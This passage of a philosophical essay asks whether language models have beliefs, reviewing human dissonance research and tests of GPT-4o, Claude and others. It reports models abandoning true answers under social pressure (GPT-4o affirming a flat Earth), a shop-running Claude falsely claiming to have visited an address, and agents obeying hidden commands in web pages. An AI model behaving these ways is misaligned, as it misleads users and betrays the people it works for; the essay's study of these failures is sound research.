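- A belief grows stronger over time if nothing disturbs it, and stronger still if the person keeps thinking about it.

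Few people would list any of these as marks of a believer, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum see them as evidence for a deep account. But their argument depends on the laws being true, and several of the supporting experiments are in doubt. Social psychologists also mostly study "attitudes", which include evaluations such as liking a task, and some changes in liking may not be changes in belief.

### Lying for a dollar

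The law about discomfort comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. In its best-known test, from 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do tedious work, such as giving knobs a quarter-turn over and over. They then paid some students $1 and others $20, a lot of money at the time, to tell the next participant that the work had been fun. The students later rated how enjoyable the work had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was 1.35 in the $1 group, −0.05 in the $20 group, and −0.45 among students who hadn't lied to anyone.

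The $1 group liked the work more than the $20 group did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if rewards simply made people like whatever they did to earn them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the result by a conflict among beliefs. A student in the $1 group believes that the work was dull, that she said it was fun, that only a bad person would lie for a dollar, and that she is not a bad person. These can't all be true. The first belief is the easiest to give up, so she comes to think the work was quite fun. A student with $20 has a decent excuse for lying and can keep all her beliefs. On this reading, dissonance is a reaction to logical inconsistency, usually one that threatens a person's belief that she is good, smart or consistent. To react this way, a mind has to register that its beliefs conflict, which is easier to understand if the beliefs have logical structure.

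Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory as a different explanation. He argued that people often infer their attitudes from their own behavior, as an onlooker would, and that they can do so without feeling discomfort. An onlooker who sees a participant call the work fun for only a dollar will conclude that the participant probably enjoyed it, and the participant may conclude the same. To test whether discomfort plays a role, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper (1974) gave people a dummy pill and told some of them that it would make them tense. Those people didn't change their attitudes after writing an essay against their own view, presumably because they blamed their tension on the pill.

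Another kind of dissonance experiment suggests that the process is unconscious. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe someone called E. J., who ranks twelve Billy Joel albums, puts *The Stranger* and *The Nylon Curtain* sixth and seventh, and chooses one of those two to take home. When he later ranks the twelve again, the one he chose moves up and the other moves down, as if he were justifying his choice. In 2001 Matthew Lieberman and colleagues tried this kind of procedure with people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new conscious memories. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that the shift was considerably larger in the amnesiacs, and that among other people it appears only in those who have forgotten their first ranking.

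In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out a flaw in this procedure. Rankings are imprecise, so E. J. may put *The Stranger* sixth although he slightly prefers *The Nylon Curtain*. If he then takes *The Nylon Curtain* home, his choice reveals a preference that the first ranking missed, and the second ranking will probably reveal it too. Across many people, the chosen items will tend to rise and the rejected ones to fall even if nobody's preferences change. Forgetting could make this worse, because people who remember their first ranking can repeat it, while amnesiacs have to rank the items afresh. Experiments that correct for the flaw have still found some shift, but the result with amnesiacs is weak evidence that unconscious dissonance changed what they thought. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, a plan for a cross-cultural study, cites many such concerns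 and turns instead to data from induced-compliance experiments, in which people act against their own views.

### The multi-laboratory replication

Induced compliance also has problems. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024) led a new test of it, reported in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. The 39 laboratories involved recruited 4,898 participants, making it the largest study of cognitive dissonance to date (Sleegers, 2024, *When Replication Fails*). The laboratories were in 19 countries (Association for Psychological Science, *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*).

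The researchers followed a design from 1983 in which people write an essay in favour of something they oppose. Some participants had a lot of choice about whether to write it, and others had little. People who choose to write the essay can't blame anybody else for it, so dissonance theory predicts they will change their attitudes more.

Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Investigators at University of Toulouse Detail Findings in Psychological Science* (2024) reports that attitudes changed about as much with low choice as with high choice, and the difference was not significant. But people who argued against their own view shifted more than people who wrote a neutral essay. The pattern held in further analyses for *A Multilab Replication* that excluded some of the data, allowed for differences between laboratories, or measured attitudes in another way.

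So arguing for a position seems to make people more favourable to it. Dissonance might be the reason, but people might also persuade themselves by thinking up good arguments. A defender of the theory can say that even the low-choice group felt free enough to experience dissonance. The replication also didn't repeat the experiment with $1 and $20, which varied the reward rather than the degree of choice. But the explanation of that experiment also assumes that people change their minds when they have no outside excuse for what they did, and the largest test of that idea found no evidence for it.

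### Polarization, the sleeper effect and automatic acceptance

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum illustrate polarization with someone who has told all her friends and family how wonderful her cult is. Faced with undeniable evidence of its failings, she concentrates on its good qualities and comes to believe in it more. Their source is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter about a small group whose leader, Dorothy Martin, had predicted a catastrophic flood. The flood didn't come, and according to the book, the group then tried harder to win converts.

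In 2025 Thomas Kelly used newly unsealed papers to argue that this account is false. According to Kelly, the group sought converts well before the prophecy failed, most members soon gave up their beliefs, and undercover researchers in the group influenced what happened. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the multi-laboratory study, also draws on new archival work on the book and on research into military conscription and fraternity hazing. If Kelly is right, the classic example of polarization is closer to a case of people giving up a belief when the evidence goes against it.

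Experiments on ordinary political beliefs also give the law little support. Some early studies reported a "backfire effect", in which a factual correction strengthened the false belief. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on more than 10,000 people, across 52 issues, and found no reliable backfire. On average, people's beliefs became more accurate. Backfire may still happen among people whose whole social life depends on a belief, like the cult member, but that is a much narrower claim, and the best evidence for it was the story of Martin's group.

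In the sleeper effect, a claim that people first reject because of its source becomes more believable to them over time. In Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's example, someone reads in the *New York Post* that Barack Obama is a Muslim and dismisses it because she doesn't trust the paper. Weeks later she finds the claim more believable, because she remembers it but no longer connects it with the *Post*. They cite a 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín, which found the effect only under certain conditions, such as when the message made a strong impression to begin with. The effect gives little support to a general law that beliefs strengthen when nothing disturbs them, since the reader in the example has lost her reason for doubt.

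The sleeper effect is difficult for dispositionalists because they have to explain why this particular disposition strengthens, and the fading memory of the source explains that better than anything in a list of dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object instead that it is unclear why a disposition would get stronger if nothing triggers it, but this can happen. A rubber band, for example, becomes more brittle after years in a drawer, without anyone stretching it.

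People have long disagreed about the remaining law, automatic acceptance. On the view named after Descartes, a person first understands a claim and then accepts it, rejects it or suspends judgment. On the view named after Spinoza, understanding a claim already involves believing it, and rejecting it is a second step. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, acceptance on Spinoza's view takes no effort and happens even without attention, while rejection takes attention and working memory. The two views therefore make different predictions about distracted people. If accepting and rejecting are equally demanding, distraction should interfere with both, but if only rejection takes effort, distracted people should end up believing things they know to be false.

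In 1990 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about the meanings of unfamiliar words, each followed by "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded, and participants had to press a button. These interruptions led people to later remember false statements as true, but not true statements as false, as Spinoza's view predicts. However, Uri Hasson and colleagues found in 2005 that the effect disappeared for statements that are informative when false. Learning that someone doesn't own a television tells you something about him, whereas learning that a made-up word doesn't mean "star" tells you almost nothing. People in the original experiment may have had nothing useful to store about the false statements.

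### What is left of the laws

People often dislike hearing that they are wrong. They tend to favor positions more after arguing for them, they forget where they heard things, and under some conditions they accept false claims when distracted. These findings are modest, since much of this work concerns memory and motivation in general, and common sense would have predicted a good part of it. The card-sorting and inference experiments are better evidence for structured representations than any of the research on dissonance.

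None of this refutes psychofunctionalism, because a psychofunctionalist can drop a proposed law that fails. But she can't treat the current list of laws as a definition of belief. On Lewis's method, a belief is whatever fits the whole theory, so if the theory includes the law that free choice increases attitude change, and that law is false of people, then strictly speaking nobody has any beliefs. The usual solution is to require a state to fit only most of the theory, or its most important parts, but then someone has to specify which parts those are.

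### GPT-4o on Putin

Researchers have also tried dissonance experiments on language models. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. The model then rated Putin's leadership and his effect on Russia on seven-point scales. The researchers said the rating task was unrelated and told the model to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions".

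The ratings still matched the slant of the essays. Lehr and colleagues standardized the scores so that the overall average was about 0 and one unit was one standard deviation. The average was 1.04 after a favourable essay, 0.00 after an essay on statistics and −1.03 after a hostile one.

This result might only show that a model tends to continue in the tone of the text before it. To rule that out, Lehr and colleagues ran a second study with 900 conversations. In half, they ordered the model to write a particular kind of essay, and in the other half they told it that it was free to choose which kind to write but that one kind would be more useful to them.

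| | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| After a favourable essay | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| After an essay on statistics | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| After a hostile essay | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the favourable and hostile conditions was 1.76 without choice and 2.32 with it, so about three-quarters of the effect didn't depend on choice. The effect of choice was clear for the favourable essays. It was smaller for the hostile ones, where it fell just short of significance when the analysis used only the model's numerical ratings and not its verbal answers. Differences in the essays' quality, as rated by another language model, Claude 3.5, didn't explain the effect of choice.

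Lehr and colleagues call these effects "enormous" compared with those in human experiments. The comparison is misleading because the standard measure of effect size divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores. People's ratings of Putin vary widely, since some admire him and others oppose him, but 150 conversations with a single model are more like 150 interviews with one person. The model's ratings vary little, so even a modest shift in their average produces a huge effect size.

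Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study in three ways, varying whether the model wrote the essay or the user pasted it in. The ratings shifted in the direction of the essay in both cases. If a model rates Putin more highly after reading somebody else's essay, it is hard to see the shift as an effort to justify its own behaviour. But these experiments test the effect of the essay, not the additional effect of choice. Cummins and colleagues argue that small, arbitrary changes in wording often have large effects on a model's output, and that nothing shows the wording that offers a choice to be any different. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) respond in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they only ever claimed that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and that new data undermine the criticism.

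In the multi-laboratory replication, people's attitudes changed about equally with high and low choice. This makes the effect of choice on GPT-4o more puzzling, because Lehr and colleagues treat sensitivity to choice as the sign of a humanlike process and describe attitude change without choice as unusual in people. GPT-4o seems to have behaved more like the people described in psychology textbooks than like the participants in the largest experiment. It may have learned the pattern partly from descriptions of dissonance experiments, which were presumably common in its training text.

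### Newer models and the word "your"

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas. They first recorded each model's preferred answer on a seven-point scale. They then presented the dilemma again with a different answer, falsely described as the model's own earlier answer, the user's or another AI's. They counted the model as committed if it gave the planted answer a higher probability than the answer it had originally preferred.

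GPT-4o committed to the planted answer in 91 per cent of cases when it was labelled as GPT-4o's own, 44 per cent when it was labelled as the user's and 17 per cent when it was labelled as another AI's. This suggests that GPT-4o responds to the difference between its own text and a user's, at least when a label marks it, whereas Cummins and colleagues say that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish the two. GPT-4o had never given the planted answer, so the label alone was enough. In a follow-up on 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o committed in 81 per cent of cases when the prompt began "Note that your previous answer was", and in 13 per cent when the prompt left out "your".

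Wang and Koch found much weaker effects in most of the newer models. When they described the planted answer as the model's previous one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed to it in 19 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 12 per cent. They link the difference to developers' efforts to make models less sycophantic (less ready to agree with whatever a user says). Newer models are also generally more capable, so the study doesn't show which change was responsible.

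Wang and Koch gave each committed model an argument for its original answer. Seven of the eight models still favoured the planted answer in between 26 and 47 per cent of cases, and the eighth, Qwen-2.5, did so in 86 per cent. How Wang and Koch had described the planted answer made no detectable difference at this stage. This persistence is a little like human commitment, though a model might favour an answer only because it has just seen it twice.

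Models seem to treat factual claims differently from opinions and moral judgments. Wang and Koch found that models, like people, moved readily toward moral positions close to their own and much less toward distant ones. They found no such pattern in most of the models they tested on a small set of factual questions. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), by Kristina Lerman and her co-authors, gave four models conflicting evidence on 12 claims in health science, varying the quality of the evidence and the authority of its source. Some models were much easier to persuade than others, but evidence for clearly false claims barely moved any of them. How a model changes its opinion of Putin or its answer to a moral dilemma may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles the claim that Paris is the capital of France.

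### Imitation and mechanism

Training on human text could produce the results with GPT-4o without any dissonance. People who have just praised a politician at length usually go on to speak well of him, especially if they wrote the praise voluntarily, since people who write under orders often distance themselves from what they wrote. A model trained to predict text could learn both patterns. It would then give Putin higher ratings after a "freely chosen" essay, even if it had no discomfort to relieve and no belief that it was a good person.

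In dissonance theory, inconsistency causes discomfort, which causes attitudes to change. The dummy-pill experiment tried to interrupt this process at the discomfort stage. To do the same with a language model, researchers would have to find an internal state that inconsistency increases, suppress it, and check whether the model's ratings still shifted. Lehr and colleagues measured only the model's answers, and they say they can't tell how closely its workings resemble those of people.

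*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) shows that different procedures can produce similar results. The researchers built simulated people from a language model and gave them explicit steps for making decisions. One version followed Festinger's theory of dissonance, another Bem's theory of self-perception, and a third Elliot Aronson's theory that people protect their view of themselves. A minimal version without these steps showed no attitude change in any condition. The difference from GPT-4o suggests that dissonance-like behaviour depends heavily on how researchers set up the model.

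A student who decides that the work was fun presumably still thinks so on her way home, but GPT-4o's essay affects only the conversation it belongs to. In a new conversation, the model will rate Putin as if it had never written the essay. Its weights stay fixed between conversations, so nothing corresponding to the sleeper effect can happen in them.

A superficialist may not care whether the behaviour is imitation, but she can still ask whether the dispositions are stable enough to count as belief. An opinion that depends on the word "your" is a poor candidate. Psychofunctionalists also require the right mechanism, but if they insist on the human one, they face the objection that nonhuman minds could have beliefs too.

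### The rational alien

Part of functionalism's original appeal was that it allowed a Martian to be in pain without having a human brain. Block's charge of chauvinism is that psychofunctionalism excludes the Martian again, this time for having the wrong psychology. Applied to dissonance, the objection runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a state is a belief only if it obeys the laws that psychologists have found for human belief.
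2. Suppose that one of these laws says that contrary evidence causes discomfort, which people relieve by the easiest route.
3. An alien could gather evidence, draw conclusions from it and act on them, but feel no discomfort on learning that it was wrong. It would just change its mind.
4. By 1 and 2, the alien has no beliefs.
5. But the alien seems to be an excellent believer, and better at it than we are.
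6. So either 1 or 2 is false.

The multi-laboratory study casts doubt on a prediction of the second premise, but it doesn't refute the objection. Some of the laws psychologists eventually confirm will probably reflect peculiarities of human memory, emotion or social life, and an alien could lack those peculiarities too.

One reply is that only some of the laws are essential to belief. A belief has to respond to evidence, serve as a premise in reasoning and guide action, and the alien's states do all of this. Dissonance would then arise from having beliefs and also wanting to think well of oneself, and a creature without that desire could still have beliefs.

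This reply is plausible, but it needs a principle for choosing the essential laws. If psychofunctionalists choose the laws that match what everyone already thinks about belief, they have become common-sense functionalists. They could instead choose the laws that explain the others. For example, someone can't feel a conflict between two beliefs unless her mind can bring them together, so the ability to combine beliefs in inference explains part of dissonance, while dissonance doesn't explain inference. On this version, whether a language model has beliefs depends on whether it has states that respond to evidence, combine in inference and guide what it does. Failing to show dissonance wouldn't count against its having beliefs, and showing it would be almost no evidence that it has them.

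Another reply is that "belief" names a natural kind, as "gold" does. People used the word "gold" before they knew about atomic numbers, and they were sometimes wrong about which yellow metals were gold. Likewise, people may have named a type of state they found in themselves and left it to science to find out what it is. A psychofunctionalist who gives this reply can accept that the alien has no beliefs if its states turn out to be of a different kind. The alien would still have states that play a similar role, and its lack of beliefs would not show how intelligent it is or how we should treat it.

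The comparison with gold doesn't have to exclude the alien, because members of a natural kind can lack typical features, as an albino tiger lacks orange fur. The alien could belong to the kind if the same underlying mechanism produces human and alien belief and the alien lacks only the emotional reaction. If this reply is right, behaviour alone can't settle whether language models have beliefs. A model could reproduce every textbook result by predicting text without having any beliefs, and a model whose internal states work in the relevant way could have beliefs even if it failed all the dissonance tests.

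A psychofunctionalist could also define belief separately for each type of mind, so that human beliefs follow human laws and alien beliefs follow alien laws. This avoids chauvinism, but the psychofunctionalist must still explain why both count as belief, probably by appealing to a general role of the kind in the first reply. The definition also requires each type of mind to have reasonably stable laws. Among the models Wang and Koch tested, the tendency to commit to a supposed earlier answer ranged from 100 per cent in Qwen-2.5 to 12 per cent in GPT-5.4. If a change in training can nearly eliminate a law of machine belief, that law is a doubtful guide to what machine belief is.

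## Behavioural tests of language models

On a superficial account of belief, most of the evidence about whether a language model believes something is in what it says and does. One correct answer proves little, because a belief is a pattern of dispositions. To find that pattern, researchers have to ask about the same fact in different ways, argue with the model, and see what it goes on to say and do.

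### Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*

Schwitzgebel spells out this pattern for belief*, his substitute for belief when nobody knows whether a system is conscious. A language model believes* that P if it meets these conditions well enough:

- When someone asks about P directly, it consistently says that P.
- It often says that P when P bears on something else it is writing, such as the answer to a related question.
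- It rarely denies P, denies something that obviously follows from P, or writes as if it didn't know whether P.
- When P and its other beliefs* obviously imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly says that Q or enters a state that makes it more likely to say so later.
- These dispositions stay fairly stable unless the model meets new evidence against P.

Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves the conditions vague. He thinks an attribution of belief* only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand, and a doctor checking a dose needs more reliability than someone checking a pub quiz answer.

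He thinks models do well with facts as widely known as Paris being the capital of France. A model with this belief* should be able to state it when asked directly, which is easy. It should also leave Paris out of a tour for someone who wants to avoid the French capital, and name the Seine when asked which river runs through the capital.

Questions about the periodic table produced less consistent answers. On 11 March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, which element is two to the right of manganese. Claude answered iron. It explained that manganese has atomic number 25, so the answer was number 27, "which is iron". Then it listed manganese as 25, iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. At other times it answered correctly, or just gave a wrong answer. Schwitzgebel concludes that Claude probably had no belief* on the matter.

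Claude wrote "iron" before it wrote the list that gives the right answer, which suggests what went wrong. Many newer models write working notes first, which should help with this kind of question, so the confused reply from March 2025 is weak evidence about the models of 2026. But a correct answer from a model that had to write out the list wouldn't show that it had already believed* the answer. The model may believe* the atomic numbers and only be disposed to believe* what follows from them, just as people who haven't yet checked whether 112 is divisible by three are only disposed to believe the answer.

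### Rewording and repeating the question

Some of the best evidence on how rewording a question affects a model's answer concerns opinions. In 2024 Jared Moore and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, varying the wording, format and language. The answers were fairly consistent, though more so on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia. The 165 people in the study were also more consistent about some topics than others.

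Human consistency is not a very high standard for language models to meet. In 1964 Philip Converse reported on Americans who had answered the same political questions two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65 per cent took the same side both times, and 50 per cent would have done so by chance. People's answers also depend on wording. In a survey that Donald Rugg described in 1941, 54 per cent of Americans wanted to "forbid" public speeches against democracy, but 75 per cent would not "allow" them. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, recounts an exchange in which an audience member objects that language models may not have beliefs as people do, and the speaker replies that people's reported beliefs also depend on how researchers ask for them.

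The reply that people are inconsistent too is fair but limited. It shows that a believer can be unsettled on many subjects, but not that an unsettled answer expresses a belief. Schwitzgebel found that ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes picked waffles over eggs, sometimes eggs over waffles, and sometimes declined to choose. A person who answered like that would have no settled opinion about breakfast either.

Repeating a question tests stability without new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, has models answer the same multiple-choice question over and over and tracks the probability they give to each option. Let *p*ₜ be the probability of one option after *t* answers. A coherent reasoner should satisfy

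*E*[*p*ₜ₊₁ | the first *t* answers] = *p*ₜ

where *E* stands for the average over the answers the model might give next. The model has learned nothing except its own guesses, so on average another guess should leave the probability where it was. In fact the probabilities drifted early in the sequence. This resembles someone who talks herself into an answer by repeating it.

Wording also affects how models respond to other people's beliefs. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tests nine models with 18 expressions, such as "I think" and "I suppose", and finds that some make it harder than others for models to acknowledge a user's false belief. A model could have this difficulty and still have stable beliefs* of its own.

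### Drawing consequences

A model might reliably repeat a fact but do nothing else with it. Mikita Balesni and colleagues tested this by further training GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3 on invented facts, so that the models couldn't have seen the answers before. One document might say who a fictional person had married, and another where the spouse was born. The researchers then asked where the first person's spouse was born. If the models had learned the two facts from separate documents and had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. They succeeded if they could write out the intermediate step, or if both facts were in the prompt.

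Lukas Berglund and colleagues had found a related gap in 2023. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the child only 33 per cent of the time. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but had trouble naming him as her son. Models did not show this gap when the fact was in the prompt.

On a strict reading of Schwitzgebel's conditions, a model that can't say who Pfeiffer's son is doesn't fully believe* that she is Cruise's mother. But people have one-way memories too. Most find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards, and a person might recall Pfeiffer's name on hearing "Cruise" but not the reverse. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would call this a failure of access. The result with invented facts is more telling, because the models had learned both facts and the question mentioned the person who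 linked them. Working notes prevent many of these failures, and Schwitzgebel's conditions allow notes, since the conditions require only that the model commonly gets from P to Q when Q matters. A model that writes notes may therefore have many beliefs* that the same network would lack if it had to answer immediately.

### Pushing back

Disputing a model's answers tests whether they are stable. In 2025 Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions in mathematics and medicine and then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers in 58.2 per cent of cases, from wrong to right in 43.5 per cent and from right to wrong in 14.7 per cent. Some of the objections included reasons or citations, so not every change means that the answer was unstable. All three models have since been replaced, and Wang and Koch's tests on moral dilemmas suggest that many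 newer models hold their positions better.

When Schwitzgebel praises models for their grip on facts like the one about Paris, he cites a 2026 manuscript, "Do LLMs Have Beliefs?", by Marianna Ganapini, Anna Sokol and Nitesh Chawla. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, the same three researchers (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tried to talk models out of five facts that, unlike the disputed medical answers, are well established, such as the shape of the Earth. They wanted to know whether models have "core" beliefs, which support so many others that giving them up would force changes everywhere. They expected a core belief to survive even an argument that the believer can't answer. For example, most people who can't refute Zeno's argument that motion is impossible still believe that things move.

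Each conversation began with a falsehood: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, or that 2 + 2 = 5. The model rejected it. The researchers then kept up the pressure for as many as 20 turns, and offered no evidence about the fact itself. They used four kinds of pressure:

- They told the model that it had no real knowledge, only patterns from its training data.
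- They appealed to friendship and trust.
- They used its small concessions to demand larger ones.
- They criticized its way of arguing instead of its arguments.

A model counted as giving in if it affirmed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgment. Admitting that it wasn't certain didn't count.

All eight models in the October 2025 group gave in to appeals to friendship and trust, usually within three to eight turns. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat and added that horizons are boundaries and that the sun circles overhead. Some of the eight models in the February 2026 group, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals but gave in to a more philosophical argument, sometimes only after the researchers had also attacked their style of debate. The argument was that a model can't check its own reasoning without relying on it, so it can't justify rejecting any particular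 claim, even that 2 + 2 = 5.

These failures matter for belief*, because nobody had given the models any evidence that the Earth is flat. But the study doesn't show how often they happen. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure if the model gave in even once. Their summary doesn't separate models that affirmed a falsehood from models that suspended judgment. Their paper also describes the conversations both as stopping when the model gave in and as continuing for all 20 turns. GPT-4o's flat-Earth cosmology could be a performance. The researchers told models not to treat the claim as hypothetical and excluded answers that were openly hypothetical, but they accept that a model might play along without saying so.

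Nobody put people through the same conversations. The closest well-known comparison is Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which participants had to say which of three lines matched another after the rest of the group, who were working with Asch, had agreed on an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time, and about three-quarters of them did so at least once. If Asch had recorded only whether each person ever gave in, people would have seemed much more easily swayed than they were. Some participants later said that they had never believed the group and just hadn't wanted to stand out, so giving in may not show a change of belief, either in people or in GPT-4o. Asch's experiments differ from these conversations in that they tested judgements of line length rather than core beliefs, and used pressure from a group of strangers rather than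 twenty turns of philosophy. Even so, his results make the conclusion of an earlier abstract of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, that all current models "fall short of human-level cognition", look premature. The conclusion in the later version is only that these five facts didn't behave like core beliefs in these conversations.

### Acting for a goal

So far the tests have concerned what models say. Beliefs also guide action, and Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make this central to the question. Their argument is roughly this:

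1. Nearly every theory explains belief and desire by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act.
2. So a system without stable dispositions to act has no beliefs or desires, even if it represents the world.
3. A chatbot acts mainly by producing text.
4. So whether it has beliefs and desires depends on whether its text is stable enough that the pursuit of goals best explains it.

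They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but "not decisive". Games are useful tests because the goal is known in advance. If a model blocks its opponent's winning move, one natural explanation is that it wants to win and believes the opponent is about to. Another is that it is continuing the record of the game in whatever way fits the text so far, in which case it might play badly if that text suggested a weak player. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change the surrounding text and see whether the model still played to win.

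Behaviourists disagree about how much producing text counts towards having beliefs. As Schwitzgebel notes, someone who thinks that belief requires bodily action in a shared world will say that a robot might have beliefs but a text-only model never could. Tool-using agents fall between these cases. A coding agent reads an error message, opens the file that seems responsible, edits it and runs the program again. Each step makes sense if the agent takes the fault to be in that file. If the fault is elsewhere, the program will go on failing, so the agent's beliefs* are tested against the world in a way that a chatbot's opinion of waffles isn't.

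An early trial showed that a model's actions could fail to match its words. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in its offices for about a month. Employees persuaded it to hand out discount codes. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, it agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it offered them again within days. It also claimed to have visited an address in person and promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic later reported that the shop had largely stopped losing money with newer models and better record-keeping tools.

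The improvement is some evidence of steadier dispositions, but it is partly due to the tools. An agent that looks up its prices in a file before every sale will act consistently even if the network would not otherwise retain them. People rely on notebooks too, so using a file needn't disqualify the agent from having the belief*, but it makes it less obvious that the network is what has it.

An agent's goals are another weak point, because they usually come from an instruction and a new instruction can replace them. An accountant also takes her goals from her employer, but she wouldn't abandon them because of an instruction written on an invoice. Agents have sometimes abandoned theirs when a web page or document contained hidden commands. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, suggest a further check. They have models choose between pairs of options that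 differ in several graded attributes, then compare the attribute a model names as most important with the structure of its choices. If the two didn't match, the model's explanations would be a poor guide to what it acts on.

Agents therefore strengthen the case that Goldstein and Levinstein found suggestive, especially for short-lived beliefs* about a task, such as one about where the bug in a program is. The case is weaker for desires that last beyond the task.

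### Who the believer would be

In the flat-Earth experiment, the model rejected the falsehood at the start of every conversation, even if it had accepted it in the previous one. Whether a belief* was lost depends on who or what the believer is. The model may have kept its belief* throughout, or each conversation may have had its own belief* and lost it.

The network is a poor candidate for many beliefs, because it can produce a flat-Earther as easily as an astronomer. In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. They give the example of a game of twenty questions, in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers yes or no to the user's guesses. If the user gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one. But if the user has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits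 all its earlier answers equally well. It had never settled on anything, although it spoke as if it had. (A model that can keep private notes could write down its choice at the start.)

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) considers the view that chatbots only play roles and have no beliefs, which is a stronger view than Shanahan and his co-authors hold. Shevlin's practical objection is that companies design many chatbots to make users forget they are talking to a character, so users will find it hard to keep the fiction in mind. The theoretical objection is that when an actor plays an angry man, the actor's own beliefs and intentions explain the performance, but if there is no actor behind the chatbot, it is unclear why treating the character as a believer predicts what it will say.

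A defender of the view can reply that training on human writing explains the character's consistency. Shevlin compares this to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a picture after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result makes sense though nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison fits early models, which drifted between voices, better than current assistants, which keep the same persona while taking in new information and cooperating with other agents. Training may explain how the assistant became consistent, but something in the finished system still has to keep track of the facts the character uses.

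In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids the argument over whether models have real beliefs by introducing "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief that P if an interpreter could make sense of its behaviour by treating it as believing that P. Interpretivists such as Dennett and Davidson offer much the same definition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define his new term. He thinks models behave consistently enough to have many quasi-beliefs, and that their inconsistency on some subjects means only that they lack quasi-beliefs about those subjects. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog post, objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. That seems right, but people can use the term in the meantime to discuss whether a coding agent "thinks" it is writing for Windows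 or Linux.

The post lists four things that a user might be talking to: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" of the model spread over several machines, and a thread that connects the computations in one conversation. Chalmers chooses the thread. Hardware is an odd choice because a company can process successive messages on different machines and use one machine for many customers. The model is an odd choice because at any moment it may be generating the claim that the Earth is flat for one user and the claim that it is round for another.

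It is natural to attribute a belief* to the thread when it comes from the conversation, such as the belief* that the user's dog is called Max. This is less natural for the belief* that Paris is the capital of France. Millions of threads would each have that belief* because they all run on the same weights, so it is simpler to attribute it to the model. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly direct questions about representation mainly at the network and questions about action mainly at the chatbot. For the flat-Earth experiment, this means that GPT-4o kept a disposition to say that the Earth is round at the start of any conversation, while particular threads lost it under pressure.

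### Why belief* is not yet belief

Schwitzgebel would hesitate to call a model a full believer however well it did on all these tests, because his account of belief also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. He thinks these are too important to leave out. For example, we want to know if someone says that P but silently thinks the opposite.

He doesn't claim to know that models have no experiences. Most scientists and most of the public think they have none, but he expects this agreement to break down soon and doubts that any test will restore it.

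Schwitzgebel's own argument about "schmelief" makes it harder for him to insist that belief requires consciousness. By the reasoning he applied to Trina and Jordan, the most useful word might also cover an unconscious robot that says, does and infers the same things as they do. He can answer that Trina and Jordan both have experiences and the robot doesn't, and that we care about this difference far more than about architecture. But he has no strong objection to a purely behavioural account, and he admits that insisting on consciousness may soon look "old-fashioned".

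### The case for modest attribution

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, think that people can reasonably attribute some beliefs to language models now, as long as they don't mean too much by it. Their starting point is that we normally treat something as having a mind if it converses coherently and knows about many things, unless we find a reason not to. They then examine the reasons people give. One of these bears directly on the experiments above:

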